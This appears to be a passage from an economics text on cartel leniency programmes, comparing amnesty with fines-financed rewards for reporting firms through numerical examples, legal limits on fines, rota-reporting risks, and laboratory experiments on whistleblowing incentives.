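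Suppose two firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, notice each other's price cuts within a month, and face a 10 per cent chance of an audit each year. Their monthly δ is about 0.992 and their monthly audit probability is about 0.009. A firm that undercuts still doubles its profit for one period, now a month. The next table gives the fine needed to break the cartel, in years of one member's collusive gain, for these two firms and for four firms in the same market.

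| Members | Amnesty | Fines-financed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9.4 years | 4.9 years |
| Four | 9.2 years | 2.5 years |

The reward roughly halves the fine needed to break up a two-firm cartel and reduces the fine needed for a four-firm cartel by almost three quarters. Amnesty alone does little better than ordinary fines, which would have to reach 9.5 years of collusive gain to break up the two-firm cartel. Even with the reward, the fines are large, and the law may not allow them.

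European Union law limits a firm's fine to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. Suppose colluding adds profits worth 10 per cent of a firm's sales in the affected market. If the firm sells only in that market, the highest fine equals one year of this extra profit. At that fine, a reward would break only a cartel with at least ten members. If the affected market accounts for a fifth of each firm's sales, the highest fine equals five years of the extra profit, which is just enough to break a cartel of two. The cap therefore protects cartels of small, specialised firms much more than cartels of large, diversified ones.

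American law is more flexible. According to Aubert and colleagues, the highest ordinary fine for a company under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, has been $100 million since 2004. But a court can instead impose twice what the offender gained or twice what the victims lost. In 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche paid a criminal fine of $500 million for its part in the vitamins cartel, and BASF paid $225 million. A reward financed from those two fines could have reached $725 million. When the fine depends on the total gain, the reward grows as a cartel gets older.

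A firm also can't pay more than it has. If neither firm in the original two-firm example could pay more than 30, raising the fine to 60 would have no effect, and the threshold with a reward would stay at 0.86 instead of rising to 0.95. A report makes this problem worse because it ends the cartel profits that might have paid the fine and exposes the partners to customers' claims, which would be paid from the same assets.

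Buccirossi and Spagnolo are more optimistic. In *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers*, they find that with rewards for whistleblowers, the best fine against cartels is below what firms can normally pay. This answers the common argument that price-fixers should be imprisoned because no company could afford a fine large enough to deter it. The calculations above support this finding for cartels with many members and for diversified firms, but deterring two specialised firms that respond to each other within a month would take a fine close to five years of collusive gain.

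Others doubt that existing fines are too low. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* uses a model in which fines also affect a member's temptation to cheat on the cartel, and concludes that most of the European Commission's fines in the years before the study were high enough to deter. If so, a reward would add less deterrence in Europe. But the cartels that paid those fines had formed anyway, perhaps because their members expected to avoid a fine or pay a smaller one.

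### What the reporting member actually receives

Amnesty cancels the fine but leaves the member to compensate its customers. Suppose that in the two-firm example each convicted member must also pay damages of 10. A member that undercuts and stays silent expects to pay 4 in fines and damages together, while one that reports under amnesty is certain to pay 10. A member that undercuts therefore stays silent, and the critical discount factor is about 0.63, the same as with no leniency programme. A reward of 30 leaves the reporting member with 20 after damages and raises the critical discount factor to 0.85.

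The reward also has to be believable, because a member with a δ of 0.9 would be giving up a business worth 63 in return for the authority's promise. Aubert and colleagues worry that an authority with a limited budget could not credibly promise such sums, so they suggest paying the member out of the other firms' fines. But that money arrives only when the other firms pay. If appeals delay payment by five years, a firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would value the reward at 38 per cent less, so the authority would have to promise about 1.6 times as much.

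Public opinion is another obstacle, since many people would object to paying large sums to a company that had broken the law. An authority could try to avoid this by negotiating in secret with firms it suspects, but Aubert and colleagues warn that firms would then be unsure what they would get. Secrecy can protect a member from its partners' revenge, but it also makes it easier for the authority to break its promise. Aubert and colleagues recommend letting firms enforce the reward in court. They also expect authorities to find promises of smaller rewards easier to keep, which is one of their reasons for supporting rewards for individual employees as well.

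## How a cartel could profit from the reward, and the rules that prevent it

A reward breaks a cartel because one member can take it at the others' expense. The members could instead agree to share it. They would collude in every period, all report at the same time, and let chance decide who is first. Over the years, each member would collect the reward about as often as the others. Economists call this taking turns, or reporting by rota.

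### Reporting by rota

Spagnolo limits the reward to the fines that the other members pay, so a group that reports itself can never receive more than it pays. Otherwise, people would set up cartels, real or fake, denounce them at once, pay the fines and share what was left of the reward.

Although the limit stops people from forming a cartel just to collect the reward, a cartel that already profits from high prices can still use the reward to win back its fines. Suppose the reward is all of the other members' fines, (N − 1)F. One member receives that sum and the other N − 1 pay it, so the payments cancel and each member keeps πM on average. In a cartel that stays silent, each member expects only πM − ρF, because an audit may find the cartel. The members therefore earn more by reporting the cartel in every period than by hiding it.

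The rota is also easier to hold together. In a silent cartel, a member that undercuts can report by surprise and be sure of the reward. Under the rota its partner is reporting too, so undercutting does not improve its chance of being first. All it gains is D, and the cartel survives if

**D ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]V**

In the two-firm example, with a fine and reward of 30, the critical discount factor is 0.50, the same as with no enforcement. The reward was supposed to raise it from 0.65 to 0.86.

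A smaller reward makes the rota less profitable. A cartel of N members that reports itself receives R and pays (N − 1)F, so each member's share of the balance is [R − (N − 1)F]/N. Silence costs each member ρF. The rota is therefore more profitable than silence if

**R > [N(1 − ρ) − 1]F**

The right-hand side is the other members' fines minus the total the cartel would expect to pay if it stayed silent. In the two-firm example it is 24, and the fines could finance a reward of up to 30. With four firms and the same fine per firm, it is 78, and the fines could finance up to 90. Aubert and colleagues give the two-firm version, (1 − 2ρ)F, and note that the danger is greatest in industries with few firms. A footnote in their 2005 working paper gives the general version with the signs inside the bracket reversed. This must be a slip, because the footnote's version would be negative for two firms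 and contradict the formula in their text.

### How large a reward is safe

Keeping the reward below 24 is not enough. If the reward has made silence impossible to sustain, the members may settle for a rota, even though it pays them less.

Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, look for the reward that does best when a cartel can use either arrangement. A higher reward makes silence harder to sustain and the rota easier, so the best reward is the one at which both need the same δ. Their model has the same structure as the two-firm example, which gives these critical discount factors:

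| Reward | Silent cartel | Rota | Lowest δ at which a cartel survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (amnesty) | 0.65 | Never profitable | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.77 | Never profitable | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best reward is 15, or half the partner's fine. It still breaks many cartels that amnesty would leave intact, though fewer than a reward of 30 would if the rota were impossible. Once the reward passes about 21, the authority does worse than with amnesty alone. Chen and Rey find that the best policy includes some reward whenever the audit probability is below half of δ, as it probably is for most authorities. But the best reward is always smaller than the one Spagnolo proposes.

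These figures depend on an assumption that favours the cartel. Chen and Rey suppose that members who agree to report together all do so at the same moment. A member could instead undercut its partner, file a day early and be sure of the reward. If the members of the rota can't rule this out, their critical discount factor at a reward of 30 is 0.80 instead of 0.50. The best reward is then 24, at which silence and the rota both need a discount factor of 0.84. This is only slightly below the 0.86 the authority could reach if the rota were impossible. Rivals that are fixing prices illegally would probably find it hard to trust each other to wait when the first to file gets a cash prize.

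Customers' claims for damages also make the rota less attractive. If each convicted member owes its customers 10, as in the earlier example, both members of the rota owe this in every period, which wipes out the whole collusive gain. Spagnolo would like the law to protect the first reporter from such claims. With a reward of 30, this protection would make silence a little harder to sustain, raising the critical discount factor from 0.85 to 0.88. But it would also halve what the members of a rota owe on average, and they could then keep the rota going at a δ of 0.67 if they filed together as agreed. An authority that pays large rewards therefore has a reason to leave the reporting firm liable for damages.

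### Watching the industry after a report

The rota also works only if the authority lets the same firms collude again straight away. Aubert and colleagues call such strategies "extremely unrealistic", because an authority that has just paid a reward would watch the industry closely and refuse to keep paying the same firms. Their model assumes that this scrutiny lasts forever. It costs the authority nothing in the model, because the reward deters firms from colluding and so no firm reports.

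Even temporary scrutiny can be effective. Suppose the authority forces the two firms to compete for T periods after each report. With a reward of 30, the members of a rota earn their collusive gain only once every T + 1 periods, and the rota survives only if δ raised to the power T + 1 is at least one half. One period of scrutiny raises the critical discount factor from 0.50 to 0.71, and four periods raise it to 0.87. The rota is then slightly harder to sustain than silence, so the authority can safely offer the full 30. Chen and Rey also conclude, more generally, that longer scrutiny deters more cartels and allows the authority to offer more to the first reporter.

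More patient firms could still take turns reporting under four periods of scrutiny, but they would have little reason to. They would earn 10 once every five periods, while a silent cartel expects to earn 7 every period.

The threat of prison is another obstacle to a rota, in which firms take turns to report. American leniency covers the managers of the firm that reports first, but each report exposes the managers of the other firms. Aubert and colleagues doubt that executives would agree to this where they face jail. The lawyer Wouter Wils, whom Chen and Rey quote, thinks a rota is more likely where the law punishes only companies. He imagines firms that belong to several cartels in different markets and take turns to apply for leniency whenever an authority is about to discover one of the cartels. This seems more plausible than reporting the same cartel repeatedly, because scrutiny of one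 market may not reach the others.

### Firms that report and start again

Chen and Rey find that refusing leniency to repeat offenders can make a leniency programme useless, although it seems an obvious way to stop the rota. Greece, for example, has such a rule. The members report together once, at the start, and use up their right to leniency. After that, none can gain by betraying the others, because the authority would fine a member that reported a second time. The cartel is as stable as it would be with no leniency programme. In the two-firm example, its critical discount factor falls to 0.59.

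If the authority withdrew only the reward and kept offering amnesty to repeat offenders, the figure would be 0.65, the same as under amnesty alone. But if a member could file the first report early and take the reward for itself, the plan would work only at a δ of about 0.85 or more. Chen and Rey conclude that authorities should be cautious about excluding repeat offenders unless they can stop exposed cartels from colluding again. Scrutiny directly prevents renewed collusion and leaves every member free to report the next cartel.

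A milder form of the problem can arise with ordinary leniency. *Cartel dynamics and Leniency policy* (Alventosa, Ordóñez-de-Haro and Rodero Cosano, 2025) drops the assumption that evidence disappears after one period. In its model, the fine depends on all of a firm's past undiscovered collusion, so firms have more to lose from an audit the longer their cartel lasts. After a report, that collusion no longer counts towards future fines, because the law does not punish the same offence twice. The firms can then start a new cartel.

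Suppose the authority finds a cartel in one period out of ten and takes 90 per cent of its accumulated profits, but takes nothing from the first firm to report. The formula of Alventosa and colleagues implies that the firms would be willing to collude for ten periods before reporting to clear their record. If the second firm to report loses 30 per cent of its profits, each firm wants to report first, and the cartel lasts only three periods before it collapses and forms again. In the paper's simulations, firms earned more on average when the first reporter paid nothing than when it gave up 30 per cent of its profits. An authority that judged its programme by how quickly cartels collapsed would miss this, because a series of short cartels can do more harm than a single long one.

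Alventosa and colleagues do not study rewards. In their model, the authority does not monitor firms more closely after a report, and firms look only a limited number of periods ahead. They note that their result fits other research that found many repeat offenders among convicted cartels. But firms might also offend again because the fines were too low or because their industry made collusion easy.

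### Cartels formed in order to denounce them

A single firm might also persuade its rivals to fix prices, intending to undercut them and report them for the reward. In the two-firm example, such a firm would earn 20 from its sales and 30 from the reward, while its partner would sell nothing and pay 30.

Aubert and colleagues welcome the possibility that a firm might start a cartel in order to report it and collect the reward. If some invitations to join a cartel are traps, firms will be wary of all of them. With a reward on offer, a firm already needs to trust its partner more before it can safely collude, and the more traps there are, the fewer partners will seem reliable enough. Aubert and colleagues would therefore let the instigator claim the reward too, unless it coerced the others into joining.

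The United States refuses leniency to firms that coerced others and to the firm that led or started the cartel (Charistos, 2019, *Ringleader Discrimination in Leniency Policies*). Since revising its programme in 2002, the European Union has excluded only firms that used coercion.

Excluding ringleaders from leniency may discourage firms from starting cartels, since the ringleader risks a full fine while its partners can escape theirs. Spagnolo adds, in support of the American rule, that a jury may not believe a witness who organised the crime. But the exclusion also makes the ringleader a safer partner, because the other members no longer need to fear that it will report them. Firms that are unsure whether they count as ringleaders may decide not to come forward. The ringleader also loses the incentive to report, though it often has the best evidence.

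The two-firm example shows how excluding the ringleader could help a cartel. Suppose the authority offers a reward of 30 but bars the ringleader from both the reward and amnesty. The ringleader is then less tempted to cheat, so it can accept a smaller share of the market and leave more to its partner, which is still tempted by the reward. At a δ of 0.80, for instance, the ringleader could keep 7 of the 20 they earn together and give its partner 13. That is just enough to keep the partner loyal, and the ringleader is still better off than if it cheated. If the firms can divide the market as they like, excluding the ringleader lowers the critical discount factor from 0.86 to 0.79.

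Charistos suggests a compromise in which a ringleader can claim leniency only if it comes forward before any investigation. The ringleader then remains tempted to undercut its partners and report them. The cartel is also worth less to the ringleader, because if an investigation begins, a partner may escape the fine but the ringleader cannot. In Charistos's model, this partial exclusion deters cartels at least as well as a programme open to everyone, and better than excluding ringleaders entirely. The model covers amnesty only, but the rule would suit a reward that the authority pays only for reports made before an investigation.

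### False and mistaken reports

Competitors sometimes have lawful reasons to talk. Exchanging information about costs or demand, for example, may help them produce more efficiently while still competing. These exchanges can leave the same kind of evidence as a cartel and may also lead firms to set similar prices. A reward could tempt one firm to report its partner for collusion that never took place.

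Aubert and colleagues propose a penalty for any report that the authority does not confirm. The penalty must be large enough to discourage false reports without deterring honest ones, because the authority can misjudge either kind. Suppose it mistakes lawful cooperation for collusion in 10 per cent of cases and fails to recognise real collusion in 20 per cent. If the reward and the fine are each 30 and the audit probability is the usual 0.1, any penalty above about 3.7 makes a false report unprofitable. A member that has undercut a real cartel would still be willing to report it with a penalty as high as 132.

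A safe penalty exists whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100 per cent, which is not a demanding condition. Firms are also less tempted to make false reports because they could lose a useful partner. But the authority's mistakes weaken the reward. With a penalty of 4, a member that truthfully reports its cartel expects to gain about 23 instead of 30, since it has a one-in-five chance of losing the reward and paying the penalty. If the authority mistook lawful cooperation for collusion half the time, the penalty would have to be at least 33, and the expected gain would fall to about 17. The authority could make up for this with a larger reward, but that would require a larger penalty too. If the largest reward that is safe for lawful cooperation is still too small to break cartels, the authority has to decide how much of that cooperation it is willing to lose.

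Informants, particularly employees, may also fabricate evidence to earn the reward, a problem that Spagnolo has studied with Paolo Buccirossi and Giovanni Immordino. A court that knows a witness stands to be paid is likely to demand stronger proof. This protects the innocent but makes real offenders harder to convict, so a reward could weaken deterrence. Tougher penalties for false reports can offset this by giving the court more reason to believe the reports it receives, so Spagnolo argues that larger rewards may need to come with tougher penalties.

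An authority could also pay only for documents and other hard evidence. Spagnolo is undecided about how strict this rule should be. Accepting weaker information encourages people to send in worthless or invented stories for the money. But a simple, truthful tip that a cartel exists may be enough to justify a raid that uncovers the rest of the evidence. Authorities had recently begun to accept purely oral statements, because firms feared that customers would use written ones to sue them.

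A firm may also report truthfully but hand over only enough evidence to qualify as the first to report, then destroy the rest to make a conviction, and the lawsuits that follow, less likely. Spagnolo blames such selective disclosure for the decline of Italy's leniency programmes for members of the Mafia and terrorist groups, which let informants reveal what they knew piece by piece and relied too heavily on their word. Spagnolo proposes refusing leniency to any applicant found to have withheld information, and counting the withholding against the firm when setting its fine.

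### Why members keep evidence

A reward for evidence is useless if the cartel's members have destroyed it all, but investigators often find a surprising amount. Investigators of the "Lombard club", a group of Austrian banks that the European Commission fined in 2002, found hundreds of documents, some of which mentioned the need to avoid or destroy traces of the meetings.

Firms may need records because their agreements are complicated. Records also help a member show its partners that a fall in their sales came from bad luck, not secret discounts. Evidence can also serve as a threat. Aubert and colleagues consider firms that can see each other cheating in time to react, so that both have an even chance of reporting first. Suppose the two firms in the running example have a δ of 0.45, too low to sustain a cartel without evidence even if nobody enforced the law. If both keep evidence and threaten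 to report if the other cheats, the prospect that cheating will certainly lead to a fine of 30 sustains the cartel.

Amnesty weakens this threat but does not remove it. The cheat has an even chance of escaping the fine, so it expects to pay 15, still more than the 10 it gains by undercutting. With a reward of 30, the cheat is as likely to receive 30 as to pay 30, so the threat costs it nothing on average and the cartel collapses.

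A reward also gives each member a reason to keep evidence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that the cartel will break down for an outside reason, such as an invention that lets one firm take over the whole market. A member that has kept its files can then report the cartel without losing any future cartel profits. Aubert and colleagues assume that an audit is half as likely to succeed if only one firm has kept evidence, and cannot succeed if neither has. Under these assumptions, a member would keep its files for a reward of 28.5 or more, even if its partner had destroyed everything. Amnesty alone would not be enough, because if the member destroyed its files too, it would face no fine.

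Together, the two firms would prefer to keep evidence only if the reward were above 144. A reward financed by the partner's fine cannot exceed 30, so both firms would do better by agreeing to destroy all the evidence. Aubert and colleagues assume that each firm can see whether the other has done so, which would let the firms enforce the agreement by threatening to end the cartel. In practice, a manager can easily hide a copy, and the reward makes that copy valuable.

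## What laboratory experiments found

Leniency is hard to study in real markets because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. Hamaguchi, an economist who has run several experiments on leniency, notes that laws change too rarely to provide many natural experiments. Authorities also can't easily tell whether a price rose because of a cartel, higher costs or stronger demand. In field studies, Nathan Miller concluded that the American reform of 1993 probably reduced cartel formation, but Steffen Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its programme in 1996 (both as summarised in Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, 2008).

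Rewards are even harder to study in the field, because real data show only the effects of rules that an authority has adopted. There are no field data comparing a reward with amnesty for member firms. In a laboratory, the experimenter sees every cartel and every price and can change one rule at a time, although the people acting as firms are usually students playing for about €25.

### Three sellers and a single round

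*Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2003) reports the first leniency experiment, run in Bonn in July 2002 with 156 participants in groups of three. Each group played once, in three steps.

1. The sellers chose whether to hold a meeting. If all three agreed, they chatted by computer for ten minutes about anything except who they were.
2. Each seller chose a price from 91 to 100. The unit cost was 90, and the seller with the lowest price took the whole market, or shared it in a tie. The competitive price was 91.
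3. Sellers that had met saw each other's prices and decided whether to report the meeting.

The authority never audited anyone, so only a report could expose a cartel. Each member of an exposed cartel paid a fine of 10 per cent of its revenue. If all three charged 100, each earned 3.33 points, at €2 a point, and faced a fine of the same amount. Under amnesty, a lone reporter paid nothing. In the "Bonus" treatment, it also collected the other two members' fines, which came to 6.67 points if all three had charged 100. If several members reported, they each paid a reduced fine and shared whatever the others paid.

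| Rule | Groups that formed a cartel | Cartels reported | Average market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings impossible | – | – | 92.3 |
| Fines only | 67% | 50% | 96.6 |
| Amnesty | 50% | 71% | 93.7 |
| Reward | 75% | 78% | 95.7 |

Sellers formed the most cartels under the reward, and prices were almost as high as with fines alone. In theory, the reward should have prevented every cartel and brought the price down to 91. Apesteguia and colleagues suspected that many sellers had agreed to a high price hoping to report their partners and collect the fines, without considering that their partners might plan to do the same.

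Only 12 groups played with the reward, and nine of them formed a cartel, so the differences in cartel formation could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the reward led to higher prices than amnesty is also weak. But the experiment gave no support to the idea that a reward works better than amnesty alone.

### Two sellers who meet repeatedly

Bigoni and colleagues tested a reward in a repeated game much closer to the one in the earlier sections. Of the 390 subjects they recruited in Stockholm and Rome in 2007, 48 played with a reward.

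Two sellers of similar products each chose a price from 0 to 12. At the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points per period. At the most profitable common price, 9, each earned 180. A seller that cut its price to 7 while its partner stayed at 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. The collusive gain (V) was 80, and the undercutting gain (D) was 116. After each period, the same two sellers had an 85 per cent chance of meeting again, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.85.

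Sellers that agreed to communicate had 30 seconds to settle on a price and could send each other only numbers. In each period the authority had a 10 per cent chance of finding a cartel, in which case it fined each member 200. A seller could report secretly, before its partner saw its price, or openly afterwards. A lone reporter paid nothing under amnesty, and under the reward rule it also received the 200 its partner was fined. If both reported at once, each paid 100 under either rule.

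The formulas from the earlier sections give a critical discount factor of 0.69 under amnesty and just under 0.85 with the reward. Two sellers who trusted each other completely could therefore have sustained the best price under either rule. But if cheats cut their price to 7 and report, a seller under amnesty does better by staying loyal when it is at least 55 per cent sure that its partner will too. With the reward, it has to be 98 per cent sure.

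The table shows how often pairs without a cartel formed one, how often a member reported an existing cartel, and the average prices.

| Rule | Cartel formation, per period | Periods with a cartel | Reporting, per period | Price within cartels | Price overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 72% | 96% | – | 4.97 | 4.92 |
| Fines only | 32% | 58% | 9% | 6.14 | 5.35 |
| Amnesty | 18% | 26% | 51% | 7.02 | 4.85 |
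| Reward | 22% | 23% | 94% | 5.34 | 3.97 |

Of the 120 cartels that formed under the reward, members reported 118 in the first period and another in the next. The last pair colluded for the remaining seven periods of their match. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that the reward brought prices down to the competitive level. The average price of 3.97 was about one point above the competitive price of 3, but it was within the range of 3.5 to 4.2 that sellers without a cartel charged under the various rules.

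Subjects tried to form a cartel more often with the reward than under amnesty alone, in 48 per cent of the periods in which they had no cartel compared with 38 per cent. Most of them seem to have planned to betray the others. With the reward, 78 per cent undercut the agreed price, and nine in ten of those who undercut also reported in secret. Cartels that kept prices high for at least one period formed at a rate of 1.7 per cent with the reward and 5.3 per cent under amnesty.

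Aubert and colleagues had hoped that such traps would make firms wary of joining any cartel. The subjects were still willing to talk, but very few managed to collude, which is the outcome that matters to customers.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, some of the gap in average prices may be a difference between cities, because Romans made up two thirds of the subjects who played with the reward but only about two fifths of those who played with amnesty. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, a later paper by the same team (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011), gives an average price under amnesty of 3.93 for Rome alone. That is slightly below the average with the reward in both cities together. Second, although the statistical tests allow for city effects, there were only two sessions with the reward, and the reward's advantage over amnesty in overall prices is significant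 only at the 10 per cent level.

The subjects were also not very patient, with a discount factor of 0.85. At that level, a seller that cheated gained a total of 336 from undercutting, avoiding fines and collecting the reward, and gave up future collusion worth 340. At a discount factor of 0.99, the future collusion would have been worth 5,940. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can break cartels that are only just sustainable in theory, but it does not test the claim that a reward can break a cartel however patient its members are.

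### Why amnesty left stronger cartels

Amnesty greatly reduced the number of cartels, but the average price was only slightly lower than when cartels were legal (4.85 compared with 4.92), because the surviving cartels charged much more.

The cartel price of 7.02 overstates this a little. A report officially ended a cartel, so under amnesty the average cartel price left out most price wars. With fines alone, the cartel usually still existed on paper during a price war, so the low prices counted towards the average. But even in the first period in which two sellers talked, the average price was 6.66 under amnesty and 5.93 with no enforcement.

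Part of the reason is that amnesty discouraged sellers who only wanted to trick their partners. With no enforcement, 27 per cent of the sellers in a new cartel immediately charged 4 or less, compared with 17 per cent under amnesty. Bigoni and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because high prices also became more common among the remaining sellers. They think sellers learned that betrayal reduced their later earnings. A seller that colluded for a while and then cheated went on to earn an average of 119 per period under amnesty, compared with 160 under fines alone. After a secret report, the pair trusted each other so little that they rarely colluded again.

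With fines alone, average prices were higher than with no enforcement. A seller whose partner had cheated could punish the partner by reporting the cartel, although both would be fined 200, and 29 per cent of these sellers did so. When the experimenters removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.03 to 3.55. Sellers who met a new partner in every period, and so had no future relationship to protect, also reported cheats at their own expense. Bigoni and colleagues infer that these reports came more from anger or a sense of fairness than from strategy.

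Feltovich and Hamaguchi (2018), in *The Effect of Whistle‐Blowing Incentives on Collusion*, studied reduced punishments for cartel members that report. They likewise separate a direct effect of leniency, which makes cartels less stable, from an indirect effect that counteracts it.

In a test with 32 subjects, Bigoni and colleagues also excluded the ringleader from amnesty. Sellers formed about as many cartels as before, but prices rose. In a cartel of two, only one member can then report without paying a fine, so this is the worst case for the American rule excluding ringleaders.

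### Why the two results differ

In both experiments, many subjects formed cartels in order to betray them, and the reward did not lead to fewer cartels than amnesty alone. The reward lowered prices in Stockholm and Rome but not in Bonn.

Spagnolo argues that the Bonn experiment was a poor test because the subjects played only once, so they could not learn from their mistakes, and because the rules for fines and rewards were not easy to understand. The repeated game suggests that experience matters. Among sellers who undercut their partner, about 80 per cent also reported in secret in the first five periods with the reward, and all did in the last five.

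Spagnolo also objects to the fines, which were low and depended on revenue. If all three sellers in Bonn agreed on a price of 100 and one charged 99, that seller would take the whole market and earn 9. Its partners would sell nothing and owe no fine, so they could report the cartel for free. The seller who undercut them would then be fined 9.9, more than it had gained. This threat was strong enough to hold a cartel together in a game played only once, even without amnesty. In most real cartels, a betrayed member still has sales and past collusion to be fined for, so reporting would bring it a heavy fine unless it had amnesty.

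That objection explains the high prices with fines alone better than it explains the failure of the reward, since theory still predicted competition in the Bonus treatment. But the same rule also weakened the reward. Sellers without revenue paid no fines, so a seller that undercut both partners could not collect anything from them. A seller that was the only one to report earned 9 if it charged 99, but 10 if it kept its price at 100, with 3.33 from sales and 6.67 from the reward. The most profitable betrayal therefore left the high price in place. In the game that Bigoni and colleagues used, the fine was fixed, so a seller could take its partner's customers and also collect its partner's fine.

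The timing of reports also mattered. In Bonn, sellers could report only after everyone had seen the prices, so a seller who undercut the others had no head start in reporting. In the repeated game, sellers could report secretly, which gave the cheat a head start, as a real leniency programme does.

Spagnolo has a stake in this dispute, because he proposed the fines-financed reward in 2000 and co-wrote the experiment that supports it. The criticisms are still fair. Apesteguia and colleagues themselves warned that victims could report at no cost in their design, and they called for tests with repeated play and less similar products. The repeated game is the better guide to real cartels, though nobody has shown which of the differences between the experiments mattered most.

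### Larger groups

In *Group size effects on cartel formation and the enforcement power of leniency*, Hamaguchi, Kawagoe and Shibata (2009) compared groups of two and seven players and offered reporters a reduced fine, full amnesty or a reward. They based the experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Larger groups broke up more often, and the reward had a "great impact" on dissolving cartels.

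Larger cartels have more members who might report. If each member had an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting, somebody would report in 36 per cent of groups of two and 79 per cent of groups of seven. A larger cartel could therefore be more fragile even if the reward were no larger.

The number of members eligible for leniency made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, since Harrington's model implies that only the first applicant should be forgiven. But subjects had no choice about colluding, so the experiment measured how quickly they would leave a cartel, not whether the prospect of leniency for several members would have encouraged them to form one. Spagnolo made the same criticism of an earlier version. For the same reason, the strong effect of the reward is evidence that it breaks up existing cartels, but not that it deters new ones.

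### High fines without audits

The simplest model predicts that amnesty has no effect if the authority never audits. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* tests this with 256 students in Rome, using the same two-seller game but no reward. Some pairs faced a fine of 1,000, more than the gain from twelve periods of collusion, but could be caught only if one of them reported.

The next table shows how often subjects without a cartel tried to form one. With no enforcement, they tried about 77 per cent of the time, and the average price was 4.27.

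| Fine | Chance of detection | Attempts, fines only | Attempts, amnesty | Price, fines only | Price, amnesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 54% | 28% | 5.19 | 4.70 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 25% | 4.15 | 3.77 |
| 200 | 10% | 59% | 34% | 4.34 | 3.93 |

With amnesty and no audits, attempts to collude fell by nearly 50 percentage points compared with no enforcement, probably because sellers distrusted their partners. If cheats cut their price to 7, a seller has to be 31 per cent sure that its partner will keep to the agreement before colluding when there is no enforcement, but 66 per cent sure when the partner can report it and leave it with a fine of 1,000. The distrust was justified, since all 20 sellers who undercut their partner in this treatment also reported in secret.

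The fine without amnesty also deterred some subjects, although nobody was checking. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that telling subjects that cartels were illegal may have discouraged them by itself, because the instructions for the treatment with no enforcement did not mention the law. The mention of illegality cannot explain the further 26-point fall when the experimenters added amnesty, since both groups had read it.

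With amnesty and no audits, sellers made fewer attempts to form cartels, but the average price was 4.70, higher than with no enforcement. The few cartels that formed charged 7.93 on average, and sellers outside cartels also charged a little more. Adding a 2 per cent chance of detection hardly changed the number of attempts, but it cut the rate at which cartels formed from 9 to 4 per cent, and the average price fell to 3.77. If an authority stopped looking for cartels because high fines and amnesty discouraged most of them, customers could therefore be worse off than with a small number of audits. A reward for reporting might lower prices by breaking up the surviving cartels, but the experiment did not include one.

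### Whether subjects took turns

In the repeated game with a reward, subjects could profit by colluding and taking turns to report. The authority did not watch a pair more closely after a report, and it paid the same people as often as they qualified. A pair that colluded at the best price and took turns reporting would have kept an average of 180 each per period, while a pair that colluded without reporting could expect 160 after fines. Even the member whose turn it was to pay the fine would have lost more in future profits by cheating than it could gain.

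No pair took turns. Bigoni and colleagues note that other laboratory subjects playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma also failed to do so, even when it would have earned them the most. But their own subjects could exchange only prices, so nobody could propose or explain a rota. One seller would have had to pay 200 without protest and trust a stranger to do the same in the next period. The result suggests that people do not fall into this arrangement by accident. It is much weaker evidence about firms whose managers can meet and plan it, and Bigoni and colleagues expect that more open communication could change the outcome.

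### Free conversation

Real cartel members talk about much more than prices. According to Bigoni and colleagues, David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn found that free conversation makes collusion more stable. People can threaten each other explicitly and can scold a partner who cheats instead of starting a costly price war.

Leniency also seems to work less well when subjects can talk freely. Peter Dijkstra, Marco Haan and Lambert Schoonbeek found that free conversation built trust and kept reporting low. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, conclude that the effect of leniency is "not clear-cut" in experiments with unrestricted communication. Their experiment adds customers' claims for damages, and they propose a fund that would compensate victims without discouraging cartel members from coming forward.

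A cartel needs much less trust to survive under amnesty alone than under a reward, so talking should help more cartels survive under amnesty, provided that members don't use it to agree to take turns reporting. The Bonn subjects had ten minutes to chat, and seven of the nine cartels that formed under the reward still ended in a report. But the subjects would never play together again, so they had less reason to keep their promises than firms in a lasting cartel do.

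### Paying employees

An employee who reports a cartel may lose a job or friends, but does not give up the firm's future profits. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied employees who could expose lawbreaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made them significantly more likely to report and did little to weaken the influence of other people's approval or disapproval, which answers the worry that money would drive out better motives. A bounty for an employee may therefore work where a reward to the firm would be too small, because it only has to make up for one person's losses from speaking up.

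## What competition authorities pay, and to whom

Several competition authorities pay employees and other individuals for reporting cartels. None is known to pay a member firm for reporting its own cartel, and amnesty is normally the most such a firm can get.

### What firms get instead of money

In June 2026 South Korea removed the ceiling on payments to individuals, but three months later its Fair Trade Commission proposed making leniency for firms less generous. According to the Korean news report *공정위, 담합 자진신고 감면 손질* (김, 2026), the first firm to report now escapes the whole fine even if an investigation has already begun. Under the draft rules, it would pay a quarter of the fine if it waited for an investigation before reporting. The Commission wants to stop firms from keeping a cartel going until investigators arrive, and plans to complete the reform in early 2027.

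The draft is also stricter with repeat offenders. A firm that colludes again within five years of a penalty or a grant of leniency already cannot get leniency. The draft would halve the discount for a firm that colludes again after five to ten years, so even the first to report would pay half its fine. In the running example, such a firm would pay 15 for certain if it reported, compared with an expected fine of 3 if it stayed silent. It would therefore stay silent, making it a safer partner for the rest of the cartel. Chen and Rey warned that rules excluding repeat offenders altogether create the same problem.

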